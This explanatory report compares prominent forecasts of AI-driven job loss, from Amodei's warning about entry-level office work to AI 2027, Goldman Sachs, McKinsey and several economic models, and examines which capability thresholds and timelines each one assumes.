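# Do forecasts of AI job loss assume a realistic timeline to superhuman AI?

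## What do "superhuman AI" and "labour displacement" mean in these forecasts?

Forecasts of AI job loss estimate how much paid work AI will take over from people, and by when. The jobs or hours lost this way are called labour displacement, a gross figure that doesn't count any new jobs that appear. Estimates range from a negligible effect to the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how firms and workers will respond, and partly because forecasters assume different capability timelines, the dates by which AI will reach stated levels of ability.

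Forecasters often describe AI capability as "human-level" or "superhuman". Human-level AI does a given kind of work as well and as cheaply as human workers, and superhuman AI does it better than the best people. Both terms are vague unless forecasters specify which work they mean.

### From capability to job loss

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made one of the best-known fast forecasts. He said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported the interview and explained how he and others expected this to happen. AI companies would keep improving their models until the models matched and then beat people at more and more tasks. Business leaders would see the savings and switch to AI in large numbers. Firms would stop opening new posts and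 refilling vacant ones, and then replace the staff they have.

So the forecast has three steps: AI becomes able to do the work, firms adopt it, and workers lose jobs faster than new work appears. The third step matters because firms shed workers all the time, and most of those workers find other jobs fairly quickly. Unemployment would reach 20% only if people lost office jobs faster than employers elsewhere could hire them.

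Any of the steps can stall while the others go ahead. Anton Korinek, Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, remarked in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, however amazing its abilities. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND similarly distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on things like productivity and jobs. They note that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists its effects. A researcher who expects general human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

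It is unclear how long the gaps last. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old delays will hold for AI. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because opening an account takes much less time than rebuilding a payroll department around software.

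### How capable is "superhuman"?

Forecasts of AI progress use several thresholds. Roughly from the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. Human-level AI on one task does that task as well and as cheaply as a paid worker, for example the document review that fills much of a junior paralegal's day.
2. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading AI company would keep even at the price of losing all its human software engineers, so it reaches programming jobs.
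3. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up, which brings the scientists at AI laboratories within reach.
4. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the milder of its survey versions, does most human work at least as well as a typical worker, such as an average accountant.
5. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work, senior lawyers included.
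6. Superintelligence outdoes the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional, and would surpass even the leading scientists.
7. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones such as surgeon and truck driver.

The Automated Coder, SAR, TED-AI and superintelligence all feature in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group has since described the first three in plainer words. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the Automated Coder in terms of whether a company would rather give up its people or its AI, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) does the same for SAR. That choice is hypothetical,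 because a real laboratory can have both. It might pass the SAR threshold and still employ researchers because people and AI together get more done than AI alone. The threshold therefore describes what AI can do, and reaching it doesn't by itself imply that anyone is dismissed.

A more concrete test for TED-AI is whether the system, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at the same time, using half of the country's AI computing capacity. Taken literally, a TED-AI could exist before there were enough chips to run it across all office work. Adoption would then be slow even if every firm wanted it.

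The definition of HLMI changes from survey to survey. One version, which Sarma and colleagues trace to an older expert survey, requires AI to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, requires machines to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and asked about machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Every task includes plumbing and surgery, so HLMI in that sense is at least as demanding as TED-AI and belongs beside full automation of labour. Even the 90% version covers manual tasks, because it draws on O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what each occupation involves,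 so an AI with no robot body could qualify as TED-AI and still fall short of HLMI.

The AI researchers who answered the survey had trouble with these definitions too. Grace and colleagues defined HLMI and full automation of labour as nearly the same event, yet the dates by which the aggregate forecasts give each a 50% chance are about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one possibility they raise is that respondents considered adoption when answering the question about occupations, despite an explicit instruction to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues seem to do the same when they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

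An AI can be superhuman in one field without being superhuman in general. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without displacing office workers. A SAR would be far more consequential because it would be superhuman at AI research, but it might still be worse than an ordinary employee at reading a diagram or dealing with an upset client. Researchers call such uneven abilities jagged. Forecasters watch for SAR because it could speed up the work that leads to TED-AI, but whether and how quickly it would do so is a separate prediction. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, progress from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until more computing power is available. A forecast that requires all white-collar work to be automatable by some date therefore can't rely on the predicted date of SAR.

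### Tasks, jobs and exposure

Capability thresholds describe which tasks AI can do, whereas labour displacement is about people losing jobs. Economists usually connect the two by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses a nurse as its example. AI can't bathe a patient. It can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, which is augmentation because a person still does the task, but better or faster. It may chart vital signs or order the ward's supplies without the nurse, which is automation. It may also create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI triages incoming patients. After these changes, the hospital still employs a nurse, but the job consists of a different mix of tasks.

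Most office jobs are in a similar position so far. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Peter McCrory found no occupation in O*NET for which Claude, the company's AI model, handles every task.

A job can survive as a bundle of tasks and still employ far fewer people. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the tasks in an occupation, and each worker spends the whole day on the remaining 10% and so produces ten times as much. According to Lichtenberg, Amodei described this case in May 2026 as a reason for some optimism. But employment stays level only if customers want ten times the output. If they want twice as much, one worker in five keeps the job. The optimism relies on the Jevons paradox, the tendency of total use to grow when something becomes cheaper to use, and the size of that growth varies by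 product.

The balance between augmentation and automation depends on who is using the AI. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic found automation patterns in 77% of business use through its programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, compared with about 50% of use on the Claude.ai website. These figures cover only one company's customers and models. They also don't measure labour displacement, since an automated request may replace paid work or may do something no firm would have paid a person to do.

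Exposure, a still looser measure, is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. People often mistake it for a forecast of job loss. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that new technologies put 47% of US employment at risk, and *No, AI Robots Won't Take All Our Jobs* (Atkinson, 2025) counts their paper among warnings of the end of employment. But their figure covers occupations that machines might become able to do, not how many employers will buy the machines or what the workers will do next. Actual use of AI also still lags well behind exposure. Anthropic research reported in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) found that adoption was a fraction of what the tools could already do.

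*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into the inputs of an economic model. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much productivity rises per task, what share of the use is automation, and how many new human tasks appear for each automated one. Two other inputs describe how hard it is for workers to change jobs. In the model, people adopt AI one occasion at a time, so AI might review some contracts but not others in the same month.

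Invented round numbers show how far exposure and displacement can drift apart. Let AI be able to do half of all office tasks. Let people use it on 40% of the occasions when those tasks come up, and let 60% of that use be automation. AI then takes over 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12%, of office work. If one new human task appears for every three that AI automates, the net loss is 8%. Exposure in this example is 50% throughout. (The actual model also lets wages, prices and output respond, so its results are not simple products like this one.)

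Displacement differs from unemployment because displaced workers can move into other occupations. In an example on Anthropic's page, 2.5% of all workers are displaced from knowledge work by 2030. By then, 1.8 percentage points of that 2.5% have moved into other occupations, and 0.7 points have not yet done so. If workers moved more slowly, unemployment would be higher even if AI's capabilities were the same.

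### Forecasts, scenarios and the test of consistency

Amodei's statement is a hedged forecast that AI "could" do this within one to five years. Korinek and colleagues instead offer three scenarios, which they say are not predictions and to which they attach no probabilities. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) compared the mildest to the effect of the internet and the middle one to the internet and electricity arriving together, and found no historical precedent for the most extreme. Some of the economists who reviewed the work preferred to call the extreme case a thought experiment, while others thought the mild one understated what the data already show. A headline saying that Anthropic "predicts" mass unemployment by 2030 would misreport this research, though it would fairly describe what the company's chief executive has said could happen.

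A conditional forecast falls between the two. It states what will follow if something else happens first, such as rapid AI progress by 2030. It can go wrong because the condition is never met, or because the condition is met but has different effects. Dates for AI capabilities are often conditional too. For example, in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

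An assumed timeline is consistent with the evidence if its date falls within the range that current trends and their uncertainty allow. Checking this requires knowing which threshold the job forecast depends on, because a trend in coding ability may support an early date for the Automated Coder but leave the date of TED-AI very uncertain. A timeline can be too slow as well as too fast. A forecaster who assumes that AI in 2030 will be about as capable as it is today has also chosen a timeline, and it may be less realistic than a faster one.

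An assumed date can easily fall within a forecast range when the range is wide. In August 2026, Eli Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and very few assumed dates would fall outside it. Where a date falls within the range therefore matters. A date at the early edge is possible but unlikely, so a job forecast that depends on it is also unlikely to come true, even before considering doubts about adoption or hiring.

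## Which displacement forecasts depend on human-level or superhuman AI, and by when?

The best-known forecasts of AI job loss assume very different kinds of AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which machines far outdo the best people at every kind of work. Dario Amodei's warning about office jobs depends on AI that can do what a junior employee does. Economists at Goldman Sachs assumed AI roughly like what existed in 2023, and the bank expects a much smaller effect.

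A forecaster may expect more capable AI than the job forecast requires. Amodei expects AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners, but a bank can stop hiring junior analysts long before AI reaches that level. A useful test is to ask how weak AI could be and still cause the predicted job losses.

### AI 2027 as a jobs forecast

Kokotajlo and colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, published their scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. Most of the story is about whether people keep control of the AI and about rivalry between the United States and China. It covers jobs in only a few paragraphs and a footnote, but its claims about them are specific enough to check.

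AI 2027 describes a scenario in which the first job losses come in late 2026, when AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. In March 2027 OpenBrain, a fictional company, builds an AI that is superhuman at coding. It keeps its human engineers to manage the AI teams and because they still have better judgement about which experiments to run. In July it releases a cheaper version that is better than its typical employee, and the hiring of new programmers nearly stops. By October 2027 AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024.

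Yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage point over the previous year, far less than Amodei says could happen. This is partly because AI also creates jobs, and partly because OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself. By September 2027 it has an AI that is better than any human at AI research, but no other firm can use it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explains that AI companies would probably release few new models during such rapid progress, because they would rather spend the resources on going faster. When he and his colleagues try to estimate the speed of automation, they start from the point when full superintelligence reaches an otherwise ordinary economy.

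In the story this happens in 2028, and there are two endings. If OpenBrain races ahead, the public gets a superintelligence by the middle of the year. Displaced workers take well-paid jobs building factories, with an AI instructing them over their phones. By the end of the year the factories make a million robots a month, and in 2029 people realise they are obsolete outside a few niches. If OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, a superhuman system still reaches the public in May 2028, but at first there are too few robots to take everybody's job. By 2029 some people hold makeshift government jobs and others live on a basic income.

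*AI 2027* forecasts that AI will do a quarter of remote jobs by October 2027, which requires AI that is cheap and about as good as a competent remote employee. Its forecast that paid work will almost entirely disappear around 2029 requires far more, namely superintelligence and an enormous number of robots.

Both forecasts also depend on the story's dates, which its writers never considered more likely than not. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that, when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Their median dates were somewhat later, so they put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 below one half.

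### Other forecasts of near-total replacement

Some forecasters predict similar losses in far less detail. The technology investor Vinod Khosla predicted in 2025 that AI would replace 80% of jobs by 2030, according to *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (Oman Observer, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). Office jobs make up less than 80% of all jobs even in rich countries, so his forecast requires capable robots as well as human-level AI for office work, all within about five years. Elon Musk has said that AI will make work "optional", which would require machines that can do practically everything people are now paid to do.

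The office of US Senator Bernie Sanders gave a longer timeline, warning that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs over ten years (cited in Tawil, 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*). That is well over half of all US jobs, so the forecast also implies human-level AI in most occupations.

The economist Anton Korinek states his assumption more explicitly. Tawil quotes him as predicting that labour itself might become optional "if the quest for artificial general intelligence succeeds". A critic who doubts that AGI is near can accept this forecast without expecting any job losses soon.

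### What Amodei's warning needs

In May 2025, Amodei forecast the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10–20%, but he did not say how capable AI would have to be for either to happen. The journalists who interviewed him for Axios came closest to giving a threshold. They wrote that companies would switch from people to machines as soon as AI agents worked at "a human efficacy level", which they put between six months and several years away. The phrase "superhuman intelligence" also appears in the article, with no explanation of whether the job losses depend on it.

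Forecasts of entry-level job losses probably don't depend on human-level or superhuman AI. Lichtenberg recounts that in November 2025 Amodei named junior consultants, lawyers and financial analysts as the people at risk. They spend much of their day reading documents and drafting work that a senior colleague will check. An AI that did this reliably at the level of a recent graduate would threaten their jobs, even if it could never replace the senior colleague.

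The unemployment figure is harder to reach. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and about the same when Amodei gave the interview. Suppose half of all entry-level office jobs disappear and nobody shut out of them finds other work. Unemployment would then reach 10% only if entry-level office jobs had made up about 12% of the labour force, and 20% only if they had made up nearly a third, which is hard to believe. Reaching 20% seems to require AI that also replaces experienced staff, or a recession at the same time.

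Amodei's own description of the 20% case also suggests that it depends on a much stronger kind of AI. He told Axios that in one "very possible" future cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job. He had earlier attributed these results to "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He defined powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do at a computer, and better at it than the most capable people. It works alone on tasks that take weeks, and its developer can run millions of copies. This definition is at least as demanding as that of TED-AI.

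In the essay, Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. A few months later he said it would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030" (quoted by Kokotajlo and colleagues in *AI 2027*). His job forecast of May 2025 covers nearly the same period, May 2026 to May 2030, so he evidently expected powerful AI to exist for at least part of the time in which the jobs would disappear. But half of the entry-level jobs could still disappear on schedule if AI that was merely competent at office work arrived in 2027 and powerful AI only in 2035.

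### How Amodei's forecast has changed

In January 2026 Amodei repeated his forecast of the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, at the World Economic Forum in Davos and in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He again gave a range of one to five years for the job losses. If that range starts in January 2026, its end moved from May 2030 to January 2031, though no one announced a change. Fortune (2026) reports that the essay also predicts AI as capable as all humans within two years, which means by January 2028.

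According to Lichtenberg, the essay calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans". This is a stronger claim than the one about entry-level jobs, because such a substitute could also do the jobs that displaced analysts might move into, which would make their unemployment last. According to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei agrees with people who expect slow adoption that cautious companies will delay it, which is why he limited the public forecast to entry-level work and allowed up to five years for it. But he thinks start-ups that use AI heavily will eventually replace the companies that hesitate.

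In May 2026, Amodei made a more optimistic argument about people working full-time on the 10% of a job that AI leaves them. He had made almost the same argument nineteen months earlier in *Machines of Loving Grace*, although Lichtenberg (2026) presented it as a new narrative in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. In the earlier essay, he expected the remaining 10% to expand until it employed nearly everyone, and he thought the human economy might keep making sense "even a little past" the arrival of powerful AI. He expected people to stay useful for some time in physical work and in anything that AI did well but expensively. He thought this would stop being true only in the long run, when AI became cheap and broadly effective enough.

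By June 2026 he was again warning that lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology, and he called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. His statements are hard to combine into a single forecast. The most charitable reading is that he expects junior staff to struggle first while most people keep working, and permanent displacement to follow once AI can do whole jobs cheaply. On that reading, only the permanent displacement requires powerful AI, and he has never given a separate date for it.

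### Forecasts that start from the AI of 2023

In March 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. They graded the difficulty of work activities that AI seemed suited to on a seven-point scale and assumed that AI could manage those up to level four. An AI at that level could fill in a small firm's tax forms but not rule on a complicated court motion. This assumption about AI's capability is unusually clear and falls far short of superhuman AI.

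The 300 million is still an exposure figure. It adds up the exposed parts of many people's jobs, and Briggs and Kodnani expected most of those people to keep working. Goldman Sachs' forecast of actual unemployment is much milder, which doesn't contradict the exposure figure. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, the bank expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust, and in August 2025 it remained sceptical that AI would greatly reduce employment over the next decade.

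McKinsey's 2023 work includes a timeline for AI capabilities, though a slow one with a very wide range. Its researchers estimated when technology would reach human performance in various skills, such as logical reasoning, and then how long firms would take to adopt it. They concluded that machines could take over half of today's work activities between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. Kweilin Ellingrud, a director of the McKinsey Global Institute, told Transformer that in large parts of the economy generative AI won't replace even most of the work "for a long time, if ever".

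The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* is based on a survey of employers and does not specify a level of AI capability. *AI Quietly Erases Entry-Level Jobs, Desks Unfilled*, a commentary on junior engineering work, cites the report's totals for 2030: 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced ones. Those totals cover every cause of change, including ageing populations and the move to clean energy. The employers attributed about 9 million of the displaced jobs to AI and information processing, and they expected the same technologies to create about 11 million. Quoting the 92 million as a forecast of AI job loss therefore overstates that loss about tenfold.

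Disagreement about AGI doesn't fully explain the gap between high and low forecasts of job loss. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) come close to saying it does. They argue that AI researchers expect AGI while most economists don't, and that the low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4. But they were mainly comparing forecasts of economic output. McKinsey's researchers assumed better AI than GPT-4 and still projected slow automation. *AI 2027* describes AI that is superhuman at research, with unemployment up by only one percentage point. Goldman Sachs' low figure also depends on its economists' belief that displaced workers will find new jobs, as they did after earlier inventions.

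Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, objects to that use of history. He told Transformer that many models treat AI as a one-time shock, like the steam engine, although its abilities keep growing and nobody knows where they will stop. If he is right, Goldman Sachs' half-point estimate could be fair for one generation of AI but a poor forecast for a decade in which several arrive.

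The forecasts compare as follows, starting with those that need the most capable AI.

| Forecast | Effect on jobs | AI that it needs | Deadline | Stated or implied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025, final stage | Nearly all paid work ends | Superintelligence and mass-produced robots | About 2029 | Stated |
| Khosla, 2025, as reported in the Oman Observer | AI replaces 80% of jobs | Human-level AI in most occupations, including physical ones | 2030 | Implied |
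| Sanders's office, as cited by Tawil | AI replaces nearly 100 million US jobs | Human-level AI in most occupations | Within ten years | Implied |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025, earlier stage | AI does 25% of 2024's remote jobs; unemployment rises one point in a year | Cheap AI, better than a typical employee of a leading AI company | October 2027 | Stated |
| Amodei to Axios, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs go; unemployment reaches 10–20% | AI as good as junior office staff; probably more for 20% unemployment | May 2026 to May 2030 | Implied |
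| Amodei's essay of January 2026, as reported by Fortune | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs go | AI as good as junior office staff, though he expects AI as capable as all humans by January 2028 | January 2027 to January 2031 | Implied |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Machines could do half of today's work activities | AI that slowly reaches human level, one skill at a time | 2030 to 2060 | Stated |
| Briggs and Kodnani for Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Work equal to 300 million jobs is exposed | AI that can do moderately difficult tasks | None for the job figure | Stated |
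| Goldman Sachs, as reported by Transformer | Unemployment rises by about half a point | Useful AI, with people still needed for most work | During the transition | Implied |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | 92 million jobs go and 170 million appear, from all causes | Whatever the surveyed employers had in mind | 2030 | Neither |

### Do the alarming forecasts rest on superintelligence?

A machine can replace workers without being better than the best of them, or even intelligent, so believing that superintelligence is far off is not by itself a reason to ignore the alarming job forecasts. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service checkouts and one employee to watch over them. In the early nineteenth century, mechanical looms put many thousands of hand-weavers out of work.

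AI at the level of a graduate trainee could have a similar effect on office work. Molly Kinder, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, used to hire college students and recent graduates for basic research. In the Oman Observer article, she says a student can no longer bring her team anything that Anthropic's Claude can't do. One researcher's experience doesn't show that entry-level jobs will disappear, but they would if thousands of managers came to the same view and hired accordingly, even without superhuman AI.

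Tawil sorts forecasters into three camps: the alarmed; the patient, who expect change to take several decades; and the excited, who expect AI to create more work than it removes. He says the alarmed assume that within about a decade AI will complete the vast majority of tasks in most white-collar professions. That would be human-level AI for office work, a strong assumption that the patient camp rejects, but it falls well short of superintelligence. The alarmed camp's forecast also depends on employers adopting AI quickly and on new jobs being scarce.

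The largest forecasts of job loss do depend on human-level or superhuman AI. Normally a paralegal who loses a job can retrain for something that machines do badly. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment warned in Transformer that if AI improves quickly enough, it will pick up new skills faster than displaced workers can. Korinek told the same publication that intelligent machines would learn even newly invented jobs more efficiently than people, so workers would have nothing to switch to. Mass unemployment that lasts for decades depends on something like AI that is at human level in nearly all work and keeps up as the work changes.

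Even then, the AI wouldn't have to beat the best people in every field, because an employer only needs a machine that is about as good as the typical applicant and cheaper. Almost every forecast in the table therefore requires less than superintelligence, apart from the last stage of *AI 2027*. The speed of adoption also matters. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that slow change leaves time for employment to adjust and for new roles to appear. Sudden adoption might cause a few years of high unemployment even with weaker AI than Korinek has in mind, although people would eventually find other work.

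### When job losses come before superhuman AI

Kokotajlo and colleagues put the first job losses, among junior programmers, in late 2026. That is a few months before their first superhuman AI of any kind, a superhuman coder, in March 2027. A superhuman AI researcher follows in September 2027. By the time the public gets access to superintelligence in 2028 in their scenario, AI has for months been doing a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024.

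Amodei's dates are less clear-cut. Counting from January 2026, his period for job losses starts a year before his date for AI as capable as all humans and ends three years after it. He allowed the extra years because companies adopt AI slowly, so he seems to expect most of the losses to come after the capability. His forecast could also come true if most of the losses came first, but he hasn't described that order.

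If superhuman AI arrives late, some of these forecasts will fail, but others could still come true. Suppose AI that matches people at nearly all tasks, including physical ones, arrives in 2035. Khosla's 80% by 2030 and the end of paid work in 2029 would be impossible, and unemployment of 20% by 2030 would be very unlikely. Half of all entry-level office jobs could still disappear if AI became good enough at junior work by about 2028 and firms acted on it within a year or two. An early arrival wouldn't guarantee high unemployment either. In *AI 2027*, a company can own an AI that outdoes every human researcher while unemployment stays within its historical range.

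## How much does predicted job loss change when AI is assumed to improve faster?

Amodei's warning and most other forecasts of rapid job loss don't include a calculation, so nobody can change the assumed date of human-level AI and see how the predicted job loss changes. Economic models make this possible. In Daron Acemoglu's model, AI stays at roughly its 2023 abilities, while in Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's, the date of full automation is an input. A newer model from Anthropic's economists calculates unemployment rates for 2030 from assumptions about AI capability and adoption.

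### A forecast with the AI of 2023

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimated how much AI would add to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The estimate relied on Hulten's theorem (1978), under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by roughly the size of the saving times that part's share of the economy. The gain from AI is therefore the share of tasks it affects times the average cost saving on them.

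For his first factor, he started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For the second factor, he assumed that AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task. Labour makes up about 57% of costs, so the saving is 15.4% of the task's total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He gave 0.71% as the upper limit in his April 2024 draft and later lowered it to 0.66%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted the abstract of that draft.

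Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. Some of the later effects would have to come from tasks where the right decision depends on context and success is hard to measure.

The formula predicts productivity and gives no figure for unemployment. But it limits how much work could shift from people to AI, since AI affects fewer than one task in twenty over a decade. That limit depends on an unstated capability timeline in which firms gradually adopt AI over the ten years, but the AI stays about as good as it was in the early studies.

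*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used the same formula but assumed better AI. It extrapolated from experiments on how much more consultants, data analysts and managers get done as models improve, and estimated an average gain of 175% per task, compared with Acemoglu's 27%. This raised predicted productivity growth over the decade to about 20%, 28 times his figure.

Better AI explains only part of that difference. Raising the gain from 27% to 175% multiplies the result by 6.5. The rest comes from applying the gain to all 19.9% of exposed tasks, which assumes firms would use AI on every one of them. The formula also needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%, but the 175% measures extra output. A worker who gets 2.75 times as much done cuts the labour cost of each task by 64%. With that saving and Acemoglu's assumption about profitable use unchanged, the gain over ten years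 is about 1.7%. So faster AI progress more than doubles his estimate, but the estimate becomes large only if firms also use AI on nearly all exposed tasks.

### What if full automation has a date?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, make the timeline explicit. They define AGI as human-level AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning how much computing power a machine needs for each. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet needs very little, and walking on two legs over uneven ground needs a lot. Machines can handle more complex tasks every year, and they eventually can do everything if human tasks have a maximum complexity. If there is no maximum, some work always remains for people.

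Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the work only people can do, but it also lowers wages by concentrating workers in fewer tasks. Investment in new machines helps workers, because labour stays scarce as long as machines are plentiful. In the model, once the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks exceeds the ratio of capital to labour, labour is no longer scarce and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

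Korinek and Suh start with about 61% of tasks already automated and 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. Without any further investment, wages would fall to their lowest point when machines could do 82% of tasks, well before full automation.

They took their dates from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away:

- If full automation never comes, machines take over about 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise at a similar pace.
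- If it comes in 20 years, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before the 20 years are up.
- If it comes in five years, wages collapse after about three.

Wages collapse to the same level in both AGI cases, but many years sooner when full automation arrives in year 5 rather than year 20. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply that the wage falls from about 1.40 to 0.50, a cut of nearly two-thirds, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year. Long-run wages therefore depend more on whether machines can ever do the last human tasks than on when they can.

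Faster automation can even help workers if some tasks always remain unautomated. With the same parameters, long-run wage growth is 2% a year when the set of tasks left to humans shrinks by 1% a year. Wage growth rises to 18% when the set shrinks by 9% a year, because productivity rises faster. If it shrinks faster than 9% a year, investment can't keep up and wage growth slows. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages collapse.

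A fourth scenario is probably closer to what people fear for office work. AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks that it can't do, or that society won't let it do. Wages collapse much as in the five-year case, then begin to recover around year 9, when investment has caught up and labour is scarce again.

None of these scenarios includes unemployment, because the model assumes that everyone who wants work finds it, if necessary at a very low wage. It also assumes that firms automate a task as soon as that is possible and profitable, so it can't show what would happen if capable AI arrived soon but firms adopted it slowly. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, recommends using such scenarios to test whether institutions could cope with very different futures, which is a more modest use than forecasting.

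### Adding adoption and unemployment

Anthropic's economists added both missing steps in their September 2026 model. Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. The cognitive group covers management, professional, sales and office jobs, 62.4% of employment, and AI affects only their tasks. The other group includes builders, electricians and drivers. (The split is rough. It counts registered nurses as cognitive workers, although Anthropic names nursing among the jobs that displaced programmers might move into.)

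Six inputs do most of the work:

- Affected task mass, *m*, is the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, with each task weighted by the wages paid for it before AI.
- Diffusion, *d*, is the share of the occasions on which those tasks come up that people actually use AI.
- The gain per task, *a*, is the rise in productivity when AI does or helps with a task. It is a logarithm, so 0.30 means 35% more output and 0.80 means a little over twice as much.
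- The automation share is the part of AI use in which AI does the task by itself.
- The new-task ratio is the number of new human tasks for each automated one.
- The search discount measures how well unemployed people can look for work outside their own group. At 0.17, a former office worker hunting for a manual job counts as about a sixth of a searcher who already belongs there. A lower number means that switching is harder.

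The starting value for *m* is 0.14, based on the tasks for which people noticeably used Claude at work in late 2025. The starting value for *d* is 0.10, a judgement based on business surveys. The 2030 values are assumptions for January 2030, only three and a half years after the starting point.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected task mass, *m* | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
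| Diffusion, *d* | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| *m* × *d* | 0.014 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Gain per task, *a* | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | same as 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New-task ratio | same as 2030 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search discount | same as 2030 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Multiplying *m* by *d* gives the share of all tasks that people actually do with AI or hand over to it. That share is 1.4% (0.14 × 0.10) in mid-2026 and 30% (0.50 × 0.60) in the extreme scenario. These tasks are all cognitive work, which makes up 62.4% of the total, so the 30% equals 48% of cognitive work (0.30 / 0.624). The statement that AI performs "almost half of today's cognitive work" by 2030 comes from this figure.

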